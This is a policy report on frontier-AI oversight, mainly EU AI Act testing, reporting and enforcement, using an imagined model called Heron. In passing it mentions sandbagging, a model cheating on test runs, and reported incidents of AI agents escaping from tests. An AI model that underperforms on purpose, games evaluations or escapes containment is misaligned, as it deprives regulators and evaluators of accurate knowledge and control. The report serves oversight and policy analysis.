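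Companies might also benefit from a law with fixed deadlines because, unlike under the June export-control order against Anthropic, they would know when to expect an answer. The law would be fairer if it also required the NSA to give its reasons.

The main drawback is delay. A review of up to 60 days would keep a useful model from everyone, including defenders such as hospitals and banks. It could also delay safety improvements. If the rules treated a repair like Fable 5's new classifier as a substantial modification, the government's review alone could take longer than the 18 days the model was offline. The Commerce Department could avoid this by exempting changes that only strengthen safeguards, but it would then need a way to check which changes qualify.

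A harder objection is that the NSA might not know what to recommend. Requiring a review is reasonable when testers can recognise a dangerous capability and the company can do something about it. Tests of a model's behaviour are less reliable, so a 30-day review may produce only a weak finding, and officials could feel pressure to approve the model or to hold it back just in case. This is a good reason to begin with cyber and weapons capabilities, as the bill does, but the NSA's approval would not prove that a model is safe.

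The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company is only using it internally. This would avoid delaying every release. Unlike in June, the Secretary would have to make a specific finding about the danger. Officials would need evidence for that finding, and without a right to test models, they would depend largely on audits, incident reports and whatever companies chose to show them.

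## What must AI companies test and report under EU law?

EU law already imposes binding duties on companies that develop frontier models, but unlike the American AI Security Act, it leaves the testing to the companies. The AI Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

### Which models the law covers

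According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

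A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach the threshold in 29 days. Only a handful of models had passed it when the Act became law. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. In their statement, which appears with the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to update the threshold or add criteria based on capability. Otherwise, the Commission's staff may have to read reports on many models that are well behind the frontier.

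Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026. Despite its flaws, a threshold based on computing power lets a company predict when a model will cross it. Under *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before its release.

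The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out. Businesses that fine-tune someone else's model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

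### Four duties for the company

Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack it as a hostile user would
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
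- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

A company must evaluate a model before first putting it on the market but can do so internally, according to *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe. Article 55 doesn't require outside testers, and the AI Office doesn't run any of these tests. The Commission can inspect a model, but Article 55 doesn't make that a routine step before release.

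These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Testing an imagined model under the Code

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model called Heron, which it plans to release on 1 June 2027. On 4 January it realises training will exceed 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission on 18 January, the last day allowed.

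The company then has four weeks, until 15 February, to approve a safety and security framework that describes how it will assess and reduce risks. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample text for a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the Code but also on California's SB 53, so a company could probably use much of the same document in both the EU and California.

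While Heron is in training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as each doubling of training compute. It must complete a full assessment before release.

**Choosing the risks.** The company must assess four risks: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. If it expects millions of teenagers to use Heron as a companion, it might add a risk to mental health. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

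To set acceptable risk levels, the company defines tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, based on capabilities it can measure. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. For cyberattacks, the first tier might be completing a simulated attack on an undefended network, and the second completing one on a defended network. The company must describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached.

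The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk, so the company decides how much to accept, justifies its decision and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it has promised not to proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed the model again. This promise is the closest the Code comes to a release veto, and the company itself decides when it applies.

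**Running the evaluations.** Heron's testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the attackers in their scenarios. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Besides running set tasks, they must explore the model freely for unexpected behaviour and try to break its safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most risks and methods, so Heron's testers would have to start by about 4 May, or earlier if the company wants time to fix what they find.

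**Protecting the model.** Under the Code, the company's security must withstand at least insiders and a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This minimum doesn't include foreign intelligence services, but the company must also protect against any other attackers it expects. A model less capable than one anyone can download is exempt, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

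### When can a company skip outside evaluators?

The Code goes further than Article 55 by requiring signatories to have independent outside evaluators test the model as well. A signatory can skip this outside testing for a particular risk in only two cases.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use it, the company must meet all of these conditions:

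- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think that the risk has increased.

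The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment and had its report sent to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model in detail and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could use one of its own models, but it would rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model.

This exception is useful for cheaper or smaller versions of existing models. It would not cover Heron if it were clearly the company's most capable model, because its general benchmark scores would be too high. But an older reference model may never have gone through the Code's full assessment, so a new model could qualify as "similarly safe" to one that no outsider had tested.

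The second exception is for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office.

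Heron would need to start its search by about 6 April to allow 20 business days for the call and another 20 for testing. A company that first advertised in mid-May would struggle to argue that it had made an early effort. Even a company that searched in good time might fail, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns, because there are few qualified assessors. The exception is therefore reasonable, but it could help a company that offers terms no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office should closely examine why a company says it found no one.

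### What outside evaluators must receive

Before release, outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of access and resources as the company's own testers:

- **The model:** adequate access, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its written reasoning and internal data such as activations (the values it computes while producing an answer).
- **Information:** the model's specification and system prompt (its standing instructions) and, where appropriate, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
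- **Time:** enough to design, run and analyse the tests, with 20 business days again the suggested period.
- **Other resources:** adequate computing power, staffing and engineering support.

The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise, it could use them to train the model to pass a particular test.

The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, have secure systems, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they are given access to. They must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. That does not seem to rule out a government body, so tests by Britain's AISI could presumably count.

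These terms are better than any in AISI's published memoranda. But the Code relies heavily on words that are open to interpretation, such as "adequate" and "appropriate", and the company negotiates the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the "substantial contractual leverage" that developers have over the terms of evaluations.

### Sending the model report

The company must complete a model report before it releases Heron. The report explains how the model works, why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that judgement wrong. It includes all test results relevant to the risks, describes how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and compares the risks with and without safeguards. The company must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

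For each relevant evaluation, the report must contain at least five randomly chosen examples of the test's inputs and the model's outputs. Officials can use these to see whether the test was sensible and the scoring fair. But if Heron cheated in 5% of its runs, five random examples would include no cheating 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and the company must include any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk.

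The AI Office must have access to the report by the time Heron goes on the market, on 1 June. Customers can start using the model before officials have finished reading the report. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, by 22 June, so customers could use Heron for three weeks before officials saw the full test results. The company must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that could change the wider risks.

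The report to the AI Office is unredacted, except where national security laws that apply to the company require redactions. The US government could therefore limit what the AI Office learns from an American developer, for instance by classifying the results of the NSA's cyber tests.

### Monitoring and updates after release

Heron's developer must keep watching for new risks after 1 June, for example through user reports, bug bounties and monitoring of public forums. It must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

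A company need not provide this access if its model counts as similarly safe or safer, but failing to find an evaluator before release does not exempt it. It must publish its criteria for choosing applicants. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The company must update its model report if it has good reason to think its case for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because of more training, new tools, a serious incident or a better way of testing. If the company has deliberately changed the model, it must finish a full assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. It must also send the AI Office an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with limited exceptions, such as when the model has not changed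 or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

These rules address a gap in AISI's voluntary agreements, which give it no right to test later checkpoints such as the stronger Mythos Preview. A signatory would have to assess the model again before releasing such an improved checkpoint in the EU. The weakness is that the company decides whether a change is large enough to require another assessment.

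Serious incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. The time normally runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
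| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Companies get longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack can still be spreading while officials wait for the report, and because it may take longer to establish whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The Code covers some incidents that American state laws would not. If an agent stole hospital records and nobody was hurt, the theft would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but it might not count in any of the three states.

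### Who signed the Code?

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others are smaller companies that may have no model in the systemic-risk class, in which case the safety chapter would not apply to them.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying it restricts innovation. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed either.

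A company that does not sign has the same four duties under Article 55. Unless it complies with a European harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request), it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Act doesn't set a format for this. If Meta released a model above the threshold, for example, it could send the Commission its own safety framework and test results and explain how they meet each duty.

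Meta wouldn't have to follow the Code's rules on outside evaluators or its two-day deadline for infrastructure incidents. But the Commission has endorsed the Code as an adequate way to comply, so officials would probably compare Meta's methods with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already compares the practices of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with the Code's rule on outside evaluators.

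Signing the Code mainly makes enforcement more predictable, because the European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow it. But signing does not prove compliance, and under the Act only companies that meet harmonised standards get a formal "presumption of conformity".

### How well do signatories comply?

The evidence so far is mostly about transparency, not safety testing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much AI developers disclose, gave companies that signed the Code an average of 11.2 points more than those that did not. It attributed little influence to EU policy at that stage, because the Code came out partway through the study and the Commission could not yet impose fines. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

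*MÖVE* (June 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found almost no difference in transparency between signatories and non-signatories. It covered 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories averaged 27.6, compared with 26.3 for the others. Signatories disclosed more about how people could use their models but less about training data and energy. Part of the reason may be that more of the non-signatories' models were open-weight, and releasing a model that way requires more technical documentation.

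Neither result shows whether a company tested its model properly or gave outside evaluators enough time. *Silent Revision* (2026) is more relevant to the safety chapter. It measures undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, and the Code requires signatories to record every change in a changelog. The study coded 710 entries on companies' commitments, and its author had to settle disputes over 249 of them. If more than a third of such entries are open to dispute, regulators will find it hard to tell whether a company has weakened a promise or just reworded it.

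The AI Office has better information because it receives the companies' frameworks and reports. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed the Code and are implementing it. The AI Office has held technical discussions with them since 2025 to improve their practices. This account is encouraging, but it describes the companies as a group and does not show which of them have done the work well.

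### Are companies marking their own work?

Critics can point out that the company chooses the tests, sets the acceptable level of risk, hires the outside evaluators and writes the report. It also wants to release the model, so it has a reason to interpret borderline results favourably.

A signatory to the EU's code of practice that sends no report or invents its results may be unable to prove that it met Article 55 of the AI Act, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act.

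This works well against missing reports, which are easy to notice because the Commission will often have known about a model since its training, and the model's release is public. False reports are harder to catch. Outside evaluators test the model, but the Code does not require them to check the company's report against its internal records. An Illinois auditor will have to do so for some of a developer's claims. An employee might still expose a falsified result.

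The threat of a fine does least to deter companies from running a poor test and reporting it truthfully. Suppose Heron's developer gives the model too little computing power to complete a simulated cyberattack, then accurately reports that it failed. The report would make Heron look safer than it is. AISI also limited computing power when it tested Mythos Preview, so it may have underestimated the model's ability in the same way.

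The Code gives the AI Office some protection against this. The company promises to use state-of-the-art elicitation and must describe how it tested the model, so a specialist could spot an unusually small budget. It must also state in advance what would undermine its case for release, which makes the standard harder to change later. But officials would still have to challenge the company's judgement, and the company could argue that its method was "appropriate".

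There are still good reasons to make companies test their own models. They have the engineers, the computing power and every checkpoint, and they can test throughout training, when problems may be easier to fix. If a government agency did all the testing, companies might do less themselves and blame the agency for anything it missed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that outside evaluations address longstanding concerns about the companies. Outside evaluations help, especially when evaluators can publish results the company dislikes.

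The AI Office could check companies' results more reliably if it repeated a few of the most important tests itself. It would not need to examine every model. Companies would have more reason to test thoroughly and report cautiously if they didn't know which of their results the AI Office would try to reproduce.

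## How can the European Commission examine a model and enforce the rules?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to examine general-purpose AI models, require their developers to answer questions and make changes, and impose fines. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for these models (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024), so a developer deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones. The Commission's AI Office carries out the enforcement, and national authorities can ask it to intervene.

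By early December the Commission had sent companies several sets of questions, but it had not announced any model evaluations, orders or fines under these rules.

The table lists the powers in the order the Commission would normally use them, though the Commission can skip some. It can also demand information or access before opening formal proceedings, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August.

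| Power | What can trigger it | The company's safeguards | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | The panel must give reasons | None, because an alert asks nothing of the company |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs information to check compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline | Fine |
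| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The request must give reasons, and the company can object to the experts | Fine |
| Order to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The Commission considers the order necessary and appropriate | Reasons and, unless the case is urgent, a hearing | Fine |
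| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Preliminary findings, a right to reply, and review by the EU's Court of Justice | |

### An alert from independent scientists

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

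The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*. An alert about a model's class could expose a company that had failed to notify the Commission of a powerful model.

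An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. A few specialists who noticed a danger in their field would have to persuade many colleagues from other fields, which could take time.

The Office doesn't have to act on an alert. If it decides to, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also act without an alert, for example after a company's employee sends a tip through the Office's new whistleblower tool, or after a complaint from a business that builds products on someone else's model.

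### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The company's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

The developer of Heron, the imaginary model, ran a simulated cyberattack with too little computing power. The AI Office could ask how much computing power the testers used and why they thought it was enough. It could also ask for the records of every run, whereas the model report might contain only five examples.

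The European Commission calls informal technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before EU regulators. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the same day that more than 30 companies in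 the United States, Europe and Asia had already been sent requests.

The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how the company stops people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how it monitors a model's use after release

Separate questions about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies.

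Companies had to answer these requests, even though each was titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, which covers the models themselves, a company "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. The rules differ when the AI Office supervises certain AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. In those cases, according to the Mondaq article, a company can ignore a "simple" request but has to answer one that the Commission issues by formal decision.

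The August requests were therefore binding under the text of the Act. In practice, the Commission may be more patient. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

### What access can the Commission demand?

The AI Office can examine a model if the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must consult the AI Board first, and it may discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with the company before asking for access. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

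The Act mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets testers send a model questions from their own software, and access to source code. The Commission's procedural rules go much further, allowing it to demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Access can include everything the company's own employees can use. If Heron's engineers have a version without safeguards, the Commission could presumably demand that version too.

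The company must not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a company can't technically comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could learn which dangers the Commission was looking for and train the model to pass those tests.

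On paper, these are stronger rights of access than AISI or CAISI has, since both depend on what companies choose to provide. But demanding access doesn't guarantee the help that AISI has had from the companies' staff.

When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with the company, and what contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the developers. The company can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection is clearly justified.

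### Can the Commission test a model before its release?

Some press reports suggest that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Stan (2026) wrote this for The Next Web in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and *EU begins enforcing AI Act, expanding oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* refers to evaluation "before deployment".

The AI Act doesn't clearly allow the Commission to examine a model before release. Article 92 doesn't provide for routine testing at that stage or specify when in a model's life the AI Office may examine it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is another obstacle. According to recital 97, an explanatory passage quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), the definition should not cover models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before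 putting them on the market.

Heron's developer could therefore argue that Heron isn't legally a general-purpose model before its release on 1 June 2027, so the AI Office has nothing to evaluate until then. The Commission could reply that the Act applies to models in training, because companies must notify the Commission of powerful ones within two weeks and evaluate them before release. The powers are too new for a court to have settled the point. The developer's argument would be weaker if it were already using Heron for ordinary business, since the recital covers only research, development and prototyping.

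The Commission has stronger legal grounds for blocking a release than for testing a model beforehand. Under its procedural rules, it can order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do this only if there is evidence that, at first sight, the company has broken the Act, and if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. If Heron's developer announced a launch without having done any testing for cyberattacks, the Commission might be able to stop it.

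A company could still challenge such an order. Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and the company could argue that rules on procedure can't create a new power. Until a court decides, the Commission can with some confidence demand explanations before a release, but it can't count on getting the model.

### Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall

*Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" three kinds of measures, but a company that fails to comply can be fined.

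Article 93 gives the Commission three powers. First, it can tell a company to meet its obligations under Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. Second, it can require the company to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Third, it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The only condition Article 93 sets for this third power is the general one that any measure must be necessary and appropriate.

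Article 55, which requires companies to test their most powerful models, is missing from Article 93's list of obligations that the Commission can order a company to meet. This may be a drafting oversight, but it means the Commission couldn't use that list to make Heron's developer repeat its poor cyber test. It would have to evaluate Heron and find a serious concern, or fine the company for breaching Article 55. The threat of a fine might well be enough to get the test repeated.

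A company can avoid an order by offering commitments. If Heron's developer promised to monitor accounts for signs of cyberattacks, the Commission could make the promise binding and close the matter. This would probably be quicker than a dispute and would let the company design a solution that works with its product. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks its promise or the measures don't work.

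The AI Act also extends to model providers the general rights that companies have under the EU's market surveillance law (Springlex, 2024). An authority must give its exact reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip this step in an urgent case. Anthropic had neither protection in June, when the US Commerce Department's letter took effect immediately and gave no reasons.

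A withdrawal would work best against a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch off access in the EU. It would work badly against an open-weight model, because the company could stop distributing the files but couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

### How large could a fine be?

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

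| Worldwide turnover in the previous year | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Small developers therefore risk a larger share of their income than big ones. Basing the maximum fine on last year's turnover also favours companies that are growing very fast. If a company's turnover doubled from €20 billion to €40 billion, the maximum fine would still be €600 million, or 1.5% of its current turnover. That is still hundreds of times California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

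The same maximum fine applies whether the company breaks a rule, gives misleading information, ignores an order or refuses access to a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such provision. A lower maximum for refusal would encourage a company with a dangerous model to keep evaluators out.

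To fine a company, the Commission has to show that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The company can see the documents behind the findings, though normally only its outside lawyers and experts can see other parties' trade secrets. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made, including under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

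The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### From questions to a possible case

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had answered the August requests on safety by 9 November 2026 and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She didn't describe the answers, so it isn't known whether any were inadequate.

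It also isn't clear who received the first requests. In August, Virkkunen said that some providers had not received one because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In November, she said that the requests had gone to "the largest companies". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted in September that the Commission had not confirmed whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

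Virkkunen also said the AI Act requires companies to use outside experts to test very capable models. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, not Article 55 of the Act, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could dispute it.

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests. Virkkunen said these went out on Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, dated the Commission's approach to October. Virkkunen's date is probably the better one for the formal questions, since she gave it on the record three days later, but officials may have contacted the companies earlier.

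Both companies had replied by early December. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings can end in a fine, but the Commission can also close a case without one.

Such a case might help settle how far the Act applies before a model's release. The Act has exemptions for research, and the incidents happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission won on that argument, companies would find it harder to claim that the rules apply only once customers have the model.

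### Does the AI Office have the staff and equipment?

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

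The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but these depend on the EU's budget for 2027. Until then, a few dozen people must read companies' risk assessments, analyse their answers and prepare possible cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right for a team of this size.

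The Office can get outside help. Its Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, supports its work on testing and evaluation. Under its procedural rules, the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly to evaluate a model, or choose other experts after a call for applicants. These experts could build and run the tests, but Commission officials would still need to understand the results well enough to defend them in court.

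The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, and was in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them in September, etailment reported, citing the German technology site Heise. It did not say when they would be ready. The summer's escapes show why the work is necessary, since an evaluator that runs a capable agent on a badly isolated computer could itself cause an incident.

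ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has meanwhile begun testing models. By 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The companies probably granted access voluntarily, since ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act and the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92. Both companies had already begun releasing these models, so this doesn't show that the EU can get access before release.

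### Will the Commission use its powers?

The Commission has a political reason to hesitate to enforce the AI Act. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a large fine or a recall under the AI Act would probably bring similar threats.

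The US government could also make an evaluation difficult. If it again used export controls to stop a company from giving foreigners access to a model, the company might face American penalties for giving the Commission's experts access and a European fine for refusing. The company could argue that it had not refused "intentionally or negligently", but the AI Act has no explicit exception for this situation.

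Yet the Google fine also shows that the Commission is willing to punish a large American company while Trump is in office. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models. If the Commission did nothing about the incidents, companies would have less reason to take its next request seriously. Researchers and civil society groups had urged it to use its powers early, and Touzet expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The six months end in early February 2027.

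Because its expertise is limited, the Commission is more likely to begin with late incident reports, incomplete answers and binding promises than with a dispute over how dangerous a model is. It has the documents and lawyers it needs to fine a company for ignoring a request or giving a false answer. To prove that a company's safety test was inadequate, it may need to repeat the test with better methods and then defend those methods against the company's specialists. A recall would require even stronger evidence because it would take a product away from millions of people.

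## Which test results does the public get to see?

The public sees only a small part of what governments learn about AI models. AISI chooses which results to publish. CAISI published a few evaluations before it stopped in 2026, and the White House has kept its testing framework secret. In the EU, companies send detailed reports to the AI Office but publish only summaries. For some models, the only public account of a government test comes from the company that made the model.

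### What AISI chooses to publish

AISI's publication rule dates from February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It wrote then that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. The rule sets no deadline for publication and mentions no outside body that could review what AISI holds back.

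At first AISI hid the names of the models it tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that five models from "major labs" appeared under the pseudonyms red, purple, green, blue and yellow. All five were already public, so a business might have been using one of them without knowing how it had performed in the tests. By then AISI had also tested a model before its release, and it promised to "share more in due course".

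Its detailed reports now name the models. The report on Claude Mythos Preview compares it with other named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the results much more useful to anyone judging the risks.

AISI still doesn't name the models in some of its work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations from AISI, apparently before the one on Mythos Preview, and 22 models that it had evaluated anonymously. The comparison may be misleading because the figures resemble those from a public hacking competition that AISI co-sponsored in 2025, so they probably don't show how many private reports AISI has withheld.

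When AISI staged an anthrax test for journalists, The New York Times agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Its readers learned that a chatbot had produced a recipe for a biological weapon, but not which chatbot.

### Can a company or a minister stop a report?

Under its 2024 rule, AISI itself decides which test results to publish. But it is part of the government, and ministers can influence what it publishes. In November 2026 Andy Burnham asked it to release its briefing to him on the risks of AI. The 2024 rule does not prevent a prime minister from asking AISI to keep a document private.

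Companies learn the findings before the public does. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes reporting back to developers before they release a model. It doesn't say whether developers also see a draft of the public report or can object to it. They probably see at least parts of a draft, because AISI could hardly be sure it had left out a company's trade secrets without asking the company what they are.

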